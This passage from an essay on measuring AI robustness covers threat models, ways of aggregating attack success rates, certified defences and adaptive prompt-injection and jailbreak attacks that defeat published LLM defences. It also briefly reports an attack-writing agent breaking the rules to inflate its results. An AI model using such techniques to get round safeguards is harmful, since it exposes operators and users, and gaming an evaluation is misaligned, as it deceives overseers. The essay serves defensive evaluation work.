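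All of this evidence covers only attackers whom somebody noticed. Anthropic finds misuse through its own detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. The most skilled attackers are probably the most likely to evade all of these, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any developer. Attackers also tend to use the easiest method that works. As long as simple jailbreaks succeed, few people will bother with difficult ones, so an operator can't tell from the record whether they could use them. Once the operator blocks the simple methods, past attacks become a worse guide to future ones. Observing an attacker is therefore a good reason to add them to a threat model, but attackers shouldn't be removed just because nobody has observed them.

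### The argument for leaving out the strongest attackers

There is still a reasonable argument for leaving the most capable attackers out of the threat model. Apruzzese and colleagues start from the principle that any attack will succeed given enough resources. If no safeguard an operator can afford would stop a national intelligence agency, the operator already knows that the system would fail a test against one. The result wouldn't change any decision, so the money is better spent testing against attackers whom safeguards can stop.

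Whether a safeguard is affordable depends on what an attack would cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on everyday inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. If every mistake costs the same and training is free, the two models are equally good when:

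z = p × A

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust version is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Training the robust version can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one.

That conclusion leans heavily on equal costs. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation becomes:

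z = kpA ÷ (1 − p + kp)

At k = 100, with the other numbers unchanged, the robust model could lose about 48 percentage points and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return it. The strongest attackers are rare but can do the most damage, so rarity alone doesn't justify leaving them out.

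Raff and colleagues emphasise that an affordable safeguard may also lie outside the model. The bookshop's owner could set the payment software to refuse more than $500 of refunds a day. Even an intelligence agency with complete control of the agent could then take only $500 a day, unless it could also change the payment software. A developer can also restrict who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its hacking ability. So there is often an affordable safeguard that works, but it can work against one of an attacker's goals and not another, as the refund cap limits theft but doesn't protect customers' details.

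The claim that a test would inform no decision is strongest when the decision is already made. A shop that has capped its refunds and will run the agent whatever the test finds has little to learn from a test by elite hackers. Zhang's account of Claude Opus 4.6 also gives the claim some support. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, yet the model was publicly available.

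The claim is much weaker before launch. If a strong attacker could get every customer's address out of the agent, the owner has a good reason not to connect it to the order records. A developer about to release a model's weights may have no later chance to act on such a result. If a strong team fails after a serious effort, that is good evidence that weaker attackers with the same goals would fail too.

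### A novice with an expert's jailbreak

Even where both claims hold, the argument assumes that attackers don't share their methods. Suppose an expert spends three weeks finding a jailbreak that makes the bookshop's agent approve any refund, then posts it on a forum. A customer with no technical skill finds the post and spends a weekend copying it. The owner had left experts out of the threat model and kept ordinary customers in, but an ordinary customer can now carry out the expert's attack.

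Zhang's profile for this customer would be at or near the bottom of every row, which describes the person correctly but the attack very badly. The Common Criteria points have the same problem, because finding the jailbreak scores 10 (4 for time and 6 for expertise) but using it scores 1. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) partly addresses this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its use, since someone may publish a script on the internet. It then adds the two scores, because both phases make up the complete attack. On the general scale used here, the sum would be 11. That fairly describes the first forbidden refund, but every later customer who copies the jailbreak needs only 1 point. GlobalPlatform calls this kind of scaling "catastrophic" for connected devices.

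Anthropic's September report contains indirect evidence that abilities spread in this way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to run largely autonomous attacks. Anthropic has since found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, and free software now reproduces much of it. This evidence is about tools for hacking with a model, not jailbreaks, but a jailbreak should be easier to pass on because it is often just text.

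Publication also helps the defender, because the owner or the model's developer can read the same forum and block the jailbreak, perhaps within days. This works less well if the expert sells the jailbreak quietly to a few buyers, and not at all for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A safety case that covers only novices therefore has to include whatever novices can buy or copy.

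The owner can more safely leave attackers out because of their motives than because of their skill. Common Criteria warns that an attacker's motivation seldom shows how probable an attack is, except at the extremes. A foreign intelligence agency is at the low extreme because it has almost no interest in refunds on paperbacks, so the owner can leave it out. Jailbreak experts may not want the refunds either, but the owner should still test with their methods, because customers can borrow them. The owner can leave out advantages that customers can't borrow, such as having a cousin on the shop's staff, along with the people who have them.

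## Worst case, average and union over a set of attacks

Once the bookshop's owner has decided which attackers to include, testing produces a separate success rate for each attack. To compare the robustness of two agents, the owner has to combine those rates, and different ways of combining them can favour different agents.

### Four measures of loss

Let x be something the attacker works on, such as a photograph to alter or a forbidden refund to obtain, and let a be an attack. Write b(a, x) = 1 if attack a breaks the system on x, and 0 if it fails. The system's loss can then mean four things:

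- **Loss under one attack:** L(a) = the average of b(a, x) over all x. This is the ordinary attack success rate.
- **Average over attacks:** L_avg = w₁L(a₁) + w₂L(a₂) + … + wₙL(aₙ). The weights w add up to 1 and usually reflect how often attackers use each attack.
- **Single worst attack:** L_worst = the largest of L(a₁), …, L(aₙ).
- **Union:** L_union = the average over all x of the largest of b(a₁, x), …, b(aₙ, x). An input counts as broken if any attack breaks it.

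L_worst describes an attacker who picks one attack and uses it on everything. L_union describes an attacker who can pick a different attack for each input. The last three always come in the same order, and the union can't exceed the sum of the losses under each attack:

L_avg ≤ L_worst ≤ L_union ≤ L(a₁) + … + L(aₙ)

Papers use different names for these measures. In work on image classifiers, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses "max" for the union, while *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the single worst attack. Such papers also tend to report accuracy under attack, which equals one minus the loss if images the model misclassifies without an attack count as broken.

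### Two agents and three attacks

Suppose two companies each offer the owner a refund agent. The owner tries to get the same 100 forbidden refunds from both agents, using pleading, flattery and a fake legal threat for each refund. The owner knows from past emails how often dishonest customers use each approach.

| | Pleading | Flattery | Legal threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against agent A | 2% | 2% | 60% |
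| Success against agent B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of past attacks | 49% | 49% | 2% |

Weighted by past use, the averages are:

- **A:** 0.49 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.02 × 60% = 3.16%
- **B:** 0.49 × 20% + 0.49 × 20% + 0.02 × 20% = 20%

Agent A looks about six times better on average, but it does worse against an attacker who can choose the attack. That attacker will send A only legal threats and succeed 60% of the time, compared with 20% against B. If legal threats make up a share w of all attacks, A's average is 2% + 58% × w, which reaches B's 20% when w is about 31%. So the ranking by average can reverse when customers change their habits, even if neither agent changes.

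A's union must lie between 60% and 64%. The legal threat alone breaks A on 60 of the 100 refunds. Pleading and flattery each break it on two. If those refunds are all among the 60, the union is 60%. If they are four different refunds, it is 64%. B's union could be anywhere from 20%, if all three attacks win the same 20 refunds, to 60%, if they win 20 different ones each. The success rates can't narrow these ranges, so a tester who wants to report the union has to record which attack won which refund. (Repeating one attack also enlarges the union when a model's answers vary. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 15% per run for 15 open-weight models, rising to 28.8% over five runs of each request.)

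### Why attacks and proofs give opposite bounds

The owner would really like to know the union over the whole attack set, not just over three attacks. Let R be worst-case robustness, here the share of inputs that no attack in the set can break. Trying another attack can move a refund from "survived" to "broken" but never back, so the share that survives can only fall as testing continues. A proof works from the other side, because it shows that no attack in some defined set can break a particular input. If that set covers everything the threat model permits:

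share proved safe ≤ R ≤ share that survived every attack tried

An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a proof only a lower bound. The upper bound also depends on an accurate judge, because counting useless answers as successful attacks could push the measured share below R.

The upper bound can be very loose. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model to read handwritten digits under three kinds of attack. Training flattened the gradients for two of the three, so the model appeared to resist all of them when attacked by following gradients. Attacks that needed no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

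Measured robustness can depend even on which software library runs the attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. Nobody knows the best possible attack on these models, so they combined the best results of all 102 into a reference and scored each attack by how closely it matched that reference. One well-known attack scored 90.9% when run from one library and 26% from another. Someone who used the second library would have thought their model much more robust than it was. The reference itself gives only an upper bound on robustness, because another attack might beat it.

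The same logic applies to language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) shows that an attack success rate estimates vulnerability only to the fixed family of attacks in the test, so one minus that rate is an upper bound on robustness. For systems that make a definite decision, such as a judge choosing between two answers, Maloyan also proves that vulnerability can't exceed one minus the expected probability that the system keeps its decision when the input changes slightly. The proof covers only attacks that make small changes, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request as a detective story.

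### What randomised smoothing guarantees

For image classifiers, one way to obtain a real lower bound is randomised smoothing, which Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review and testing framework, credits to Cohen and colleagues. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system does the following:

1. It makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
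2. It classifies every copy.
3. It returns the most common label.

A small change to the original picture barely changes the whole collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If the model labels at least a share p of all possible noisy copies "cat", and p is more than half, the answer stays "cat" for every picture within a distance r:

r = σ × z(p)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, z(p) is 1.28 and r is 0.32.

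This is a small set. On a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a distance of 0.32 lets an attacker change all 3,072 pixel values by about 1.5 of 255 steps each, or one value by 82 steps. The box described earlier, which allows eight steps on every value, extends more than five times as far. Within r, however, the guarantee covers every attack, including those nobody has invented. It means only that the label won't change, and the model may already have mislabelled the picture.

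The guarantee takes a lot of computing. The tester can't try all possible noisy copies and has to estimate p from a sample. If the model labels all 1,000 copies in a sample "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 99.3%, which limits r to about 2.5σ. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the limit rises only to about 3.8σ. More noise also increases r, but it hides more of the picture and makes the model less accurate.

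Partly for these reasons, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, judged that provable defences could not yet compete with the best defences without proofs against large changes to small photographs. Tramèr and Boneh expected the gap to widen if a proof had to cover several kinds of attack. Verifiers can also be wrong. Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

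### Training against several kinds of attack

In 2019, most defences still targeted one kind of attack. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models* (Chen, 2021) later defined four levels of robustness, from lowest to highest: robustness on fixed test sets, to one kind of attack, to several threat models, and to unrestricted inputs. Tramèr and Boneh wanted to know whether one model could reach the third level.

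They used adversarial training, which means altering training pictures to fool the model and teaching it the correct labels for the altered pictures. One kind of attack slightly changed every pixel, while another had a limited total amount of change that it could concentrate in a few pixels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Attack used in training | Average accuracy over both attacks | Accuracy on the union |
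|---|---|---|
| Small changes everywhere | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| Concentrated changes | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| The stronger of the two for each picture | 64.1% | 61.1% |

The first model was 71% accurate against the attack it had trained on and averaged 44.9% over the two attacks, but it would have classified only about one picture in six correctly against an attacker who could choose between them. The third model's average and union are close because it classified most pictures correctly under both attacks or under neither. This suggests that an average misleads most when the defender has prepared for some of the attacks but not others.

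Even the third model fell short of the 66.2% that would have been possible if resisting one attack didn't make a model weaker against the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple artificial problem, where each input has one strong clue to the right label and many weak ones. An attack that makes small changes everywhere can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one, while an attack that makes a concentrated change can reverse the strong clue but not enough of the weak ones. A model that relies on either kind of clue is open to one of the attacks, and no model can do better than guessing on average across the two. They note that this doesn't show the same limit holds for real pictures.

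A system that resists a union of attacks may still fail against combinations of them. A digit-reading model was 83.8% accurate when the attacker could either rotate and shift a digit or change its pixels slightly. When the attacker could combine the two within a shared budget, accuracy fell to 62.6%. None of the refund agents' three tests covers an email that both pleads and threatens, so the owner has to add that email to the list as a fourth attack.

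*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) improved how models are trained to resist several kinds of attack. Earlier methods ran a separate search for each kind and then trained on all the results or on the strongest. Maini and colleagues found that this could produce a model very robust to one kind of attack and weak against another. They instead ran a single search that tried every kind of change at each step and kept the most damaging. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the union of three kinds of attack from 40.6% to 47.0%, though the model still failed on more than half the pictures.

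### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many defences of this period failed when others tested them, often because their inventors had used a weak or badly tuned attack. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks that needs no tuning. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth uses only its outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, so AutoAttack measures robustness to the union of the four attacks.

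Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the standard version gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They presented the package as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

*RobustBench* (2020) turned this kind of test into a public leaderboard, which also accepted results from adaptive attacks. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it listed two figures for each defence: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack had produced. The second is the tighter upper bound, which matters because later attacks improved on AutoAttack. Talluri cites one that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models.

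A standard test made robustness claims comparable, but mostly for one kind of small pixel change at a time. Dai and colleagues widened the comparison by testing 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts and distortions, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over the years, but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. This is possible because an attacker can steer a model towards wrong answers.

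The worst of 180 results depends heavily on how strong the strongest attack is, and some attacks might defeat any model. Dai and colleagues allow for this with a "competitiveness ratio":

ratio = 100 × (the model's accuracy under an attack ÷ the best accuracy that any model achieves under it)

If a model scores 30% under an attack and the best model scores 40%, the first model's ratio is 75%. A tester can average these ratios over all attacks or report the lowest. In practice, the best model is one that the testers trained specifically against that attack. The less effective that training was, the less reliably the ratio distinguishes a weak model from a hard attack.

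Talluri more recently tested leading RobustBench models and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. This result agrees with the earlier ones but is weaker evidence, because it comes from one independent researcher testing a new framework.

### A composite score for language models

People choosing a language model usually see an average, such as the Safety Index that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the five evaluations behind the score. Four are adapted from public tests, and the fifth checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. One of the public tests comes from *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), for which experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts, each with its own scoring questions.

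The index is a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers. The first rate counts for more. The second is included because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the top score.

Two very different models can therefore score the same. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals counted three times as much as harmless answers in an ordinary weighted mean:

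- **Model X** refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones: 0.75 × 96 + 0.25 × 60 = 87.
- **Model Y** refuses 84% and answers 96%: 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 96 = 87.

Y fails to refuse four times as many harmful requests as X. Artificial Analysis combines the rates, which is reasonable for a customer who wants a useful model, but someone measuring security should look at the refusal rate separately.

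The refusal rate can also hide one very effective technique among many weak ones. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% under one technique. If one harmful request in a hundred used that technique and the rest were direct, the average compliance rate would be only about 1.3%.

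Models also differ in which techniques defeat them. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 proprietary models, found that attack success rates under a single strategy differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least resistant models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but its warning that an overall success rate can hide them is correct because an overall rate is an average.

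The Safety Index leaves out some threats. Artificial Analysis excluded bias, manipulation and data privacy because the right response often depends on judgement or context, and it has put off testing for malicious tool calls. The bookshop's owner, who worries mainly about refunds and customers' addresses, would therefore learn little from the score. Artificial Analysis also tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, but tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. This fairly reflects what a determined attacker would face, since anyone running an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out. However, it may understate the safety of an open-weight model that a company hosts behind its own filters.

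Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is closer to a pure security measure. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both figures are still averages over attempts, so an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best should succeed more often.

### When to use each measure

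An average is the right measure when each success does a small harm that adds up and the mix of attacks is fairly stable. Suppose dishonest customers make 100 attempts a month to get a $50 refund. With the old mix of attacks, agent A would cost the owner about $158 a month and agent B $1,000. An owner who compared worst cases would choose B and lose over $800 more a month to guard against an attack that few customers use.

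The mix of attacks may change, because attackers copy what works. If half the attempts became legal threats, A's losses would rise to $1,550 a month. For refunds, the owner could notice this within weeks and switch agents, so the average is still a sensible guide as long as someone keeps checking the weights. The average is less suitable when the damage is done before anyone can react.

The worst case is the right measure when one success causes most of the damage, or when attackers can easily find and share the best method. If one email in 100 extracts every customer's address, the 99 failures hardly matter. The union is usually the better version of the worst case here, because an attacker can use a different method for each goal.

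With a wide enough attack set, nearly every current system fails in the worst case, so worst-case figures may not separate good systems from bad ones. One response is to compare how much it costs to break each system, as FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Chance can also inflate a worst-case figure. Suppose a tester tries 50 attacks, each on its own random sample of 20 goals, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%. There is about an 89% chance that at least one of them will score 25% or more. The tester can correct for this by picking the most successful attack on one set of goals and measuring it again on a fresh set.

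Dai and colleagues describe an alternative to reporting a single number. The tester reports the loss under each attack, and the system passes only if every loss is below the limit set for that attack. If the bookshop's owner allowed no attack to succeed more than 5% of the time, both agents would fail, A only on legal threats and B on every attack. If A's developer could fix that weakness without creating others, A would become the better choice by every measure.

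## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The two refund agents faced the same three fixed attacks, whereas real attackers rewrite an attack after an agent refuses it. Suppose the bookshop's owner adds a filter that blocks any email containing a legal threat. A customer whose threat gets no answer might write again, posing as a worried solicitor's clerk and only hinting at trouble. Nobody had a reason to write that email before the filter existed, so the owner could not have found it on any list of known attacks. It was still in the attack set, because the threat model permits any email.

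### Why a fixed list overstates robustness

Static attacks stay the same whatever the target does. The argument against relying on them is that attackers can learn how a defence works, can change their methods in response, and need to succeed only once.

Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know the design. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, apply the same principle by assuming that the attacker knows an AI agent's tools and prompt templates. An attacker who doesn't know the design can still infer much of it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an AI attacker that learns only whether each prompt injection worked, then reasons about what kind of defence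 would explain the pattern of successes and failures.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence that changing methods helps attackers. Jain and colleagues set AI attackers against defenders built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 945 contests. An attacker had up to 15 tries, each in a new conversation, and remembered its earlier failures. On the first try, attackers beat the three defenders 0%, 0% and 1% of the time. Within 15 tries, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. Extra tries might have raised the rates even without learning, so the researchers also ran attackers with no memory on three of the scenarios. With the same 15 tries, attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests and attackers without it won none.

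The third premise is a matter of logic. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that none exists.

Together, the premises give an advantage to whoever moves second. Suppose the owner can afford only one of two filters, and these are the attack success rates:

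| | Legal threats | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Threat filter | 0% | 40% |
| Flattery filter | 40% | 0% |

If a tester announces a test made up of legal threats, the owner buys the threat filter and scores 0%. Customers then switch to flattery and succeed 40% of the time. The same inequality holds for any set of attacks and defences:

max over attacks (min over defences of ASR) ≤ min over defences (max over attacks of ASR)

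On the left side, the defender chooses after seeing the attack, while on the right the attacker chooses after seeing the defence. A test on a published list is closer to the left side, and deployment is closer to the right.

Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

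Keeping the list of attacks secret solves part of the problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) doesn't publish its attacks, partly so that developers can't tune models to them. But the attacks still can't adapt to the model being tested, and most attacks on any list were first used against other systems. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of messages unchanged. The sequences worked 67% of the time against the defender they had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other two.

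Attacks replayed on a new model sometimes succeed. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that succeeded on 90% to 100% of harmful requests against four open-weight models. Forty of the resulting jailbreaks, sent unchanged to models not used in the search, succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70% on GPT-5 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 90% rate is good evidence that GPT-4o mini is weak, but we can't tell from a static test whether the 15% rate means that Claude is hard to jailbreak or only that nobody had adapted the jailbreaks to it.

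### The earlier history in image classifiers

Researchers had already met this problem with image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which leave the attacker no useful gradient to follow. Some passed the picture through a step with no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient kept changing, or used such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. These defences looked strong because the usual attacks failed, but pictures that fooled the models still existed.

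Athalye and colleagues found substitutes for the missing gradients, for example by averaging over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while keeping to the threat model in each original paper. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six. A form of adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

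They also listed signs that a test has used a weak attack. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, because they can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If the attack still fails sometimes, the tester should fix it before crediting the defence. Another sign is that random guessing finds a picture that fools the model when a gradient search doesn't.

Researchers began to test their new defences with adaptive attacks, but this wasn't enough. Ma and colleagues recount that in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen defences whose developers had already run such tests. People testing their own defence can easily stop once their attack fails, when a real attacker would try something else.

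### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that researchers working on language models had largely forgotten these lessons. Most were testing defences on old lists of jailbreaks and injections, or with general-purpose attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with four families of methods:

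- **Gradient attacks** use the model's gradients to choose changes to the text. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work. The model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries to the target.
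- **Human red teaming** took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

All of them repeat the same cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them, keeping the best and updating the method. The next table gives the main results for the automated attacks. The figures for filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
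|---|---|---|
| Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Marks which text to trust, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, or adds an optimised safety prompt | ASR above 95% for all three |
| Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | ASR of 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | ASR of 90% to 94% for the first three and 71% for PIGuard |
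| Secret checks: Data Sentinel, MELON | Runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel, and ASR of 95% for MELON |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited the scoring. One result also has independent support. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes work by Schwinn and Geisler, who reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers with three changes to an attack from the defence's own evaluation.

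MELON shows that a defence can lead to new attacks. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON flags them as the result of an injection. A search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3. When the search used full details of the defence, it soon found injections that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%. An attacker would have no reason to write such an injection against an agent that runs only once. Keeping MELON's design secret would have helped a little, but not nearly enough.

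In the most quoted result, the success rate of attacks against two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The low starting figure is due more to the underlying model than to either defence. Each entry below gives the static rate, then the rate under adaptive search.

| Underlying model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
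|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama with extra training against injections, so the static attack rarely worked on it even without a prompting defence. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a static test would have given even a useless defence a perfect score. Spotlighting may have helped GPT-5 Mini against the adaptive search, but the search's results vary a lot between runs and each figure comes from only one. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are more useful for deciding how to test than for judging how safe current models are.

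Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because it sets hundreds of them against one run of a program. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

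Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent chooses its actions before reading any untrusted text, so their study doesn't show that every defence fails. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have affected such an agent. But these defences suit only some tasks. The bookshop's agent, for example, often can't know what to do about an email until it has read it.

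### AI systems that design the attacks

Adaptive testing used to require an expert to spend days or weeks on one defence, but AI agents are starting to do that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether agents can break published defences for image classifiers. *Claudini* (2026) reports that, by early 2026, the best agents had broken 21% of the real defences and 75% of those written as exercises.

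*Claudini* used agents to write new attack algorithms. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 started with 33 published algorithms and their results. It then wrote a new version, tested it and tried to improve on it, repeating this about a hundred times. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that operators can use as a filter. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past this filter, compared with 47.5% for the best existing algorithm. The agent had not practised on these requests.

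The other target was the larger version of MetaSecAlign. An algorithm that an agent had developed on unrelated models achieved a 100% success rate against it, compared with 82% for the best older algorithm after tuning. The agent had not studied this defence, and only the text its algorithm produced was specific to the target.

The agents mostly recombined old ideas, and they did much worse without the library of published algorithms. They also cheated. After running out of real improvements, one began using longer attack texts than the rules allowed. *Claudini* nevertheless proposes that surviving this kind of automated research should be the minimum for any claim of robustness. That seems a reasonable minimum, since running the agents costs a developer less than hiring experts. The attacks need access to the model's weights, which the developer of a commercial model has but most outsiders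 don't.

Ma and colleagues automated the attack without using model weights. Their program, AutoDojo, gives an AI attacker six rounds to improve each injection. They ran it against ten defences. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, the success rate rose from 0% under the static attack to 28% against the PIGuard filter, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter.

CaMeL and a newer system called ROPE held up much better. They track where each piece of information came from and block sensitive actions that depend on untrusted text. Rewording an injection doesn't change its origin, so it shouldn't help the attacker if the operator has set the rules correctly. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's ability to do its ordinary work more than any other defence did. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) argue in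 *Gandalf the Red* that evaluations often overlook this loss of usefulness for legitimate users. A static test makes the omission worse, because an operator may give up a lot of usefulness for protection that disappears when attackers adapt.

### Whether a defence breaks and how hard it is to break

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and say they are testing whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. The bookshop's owner might care more about the difficulty, because a defence that takes an hour to break is better than one that takes a minute, even if both can eventually be broken.

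They count difficulty as security only when an attack would need more computing than current technology can deliver, as with a good cipher. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't qualify. This standard is too strict for the bookshop, because nobody would rent a cluster for a day to get a $50 refund.

A better answer is that their data show the attacks did not take much effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the search typically needed 13 queries to find its first success. Of the tested defences, PIGuard raised this number the most, to 46, counting only the scenarios where the search succeeded. So most of the defences would also have failed against a fairly modest attacker, though the search saw the filters' confidence scores, which a customer normally wouldn't. Going from 13 queries to 46 could still matter to a shop that bans people after 20 suspicious emails.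 To see that benefit, an evaluation has to measure the attacker's effort as well as the success rate.

### Comparing defences that faced different attacks

When every defence faces its own tailored attack, a lower success rate may only mean that the attack was weaker. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are also not necessarily comparable across defences because they largely followed the evaluation procedure in each defence's original paper. A static list gives every defence the same test, but the defence with the best score may be the one whose developers studied the list most closely.

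A tester can instead use the same procedure against every defence and let the resulting attacks differ. Ma and colleagues gave the attacker the same AI model and six rounds against each defence. *APEX* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which three published adaptive methods produce a separate attack for each defence.

AutoDojo's adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one, especially against weak defences, partly because Ma and colleagues required its injections to differ from the ones it started with. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate. Results from different procedures are also hard to compare. PIGuard's attack success rate was 28% under AutoDojo, compared with the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues found across four models, but the attackers, models and tasks were all different.

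### The skill of the red team

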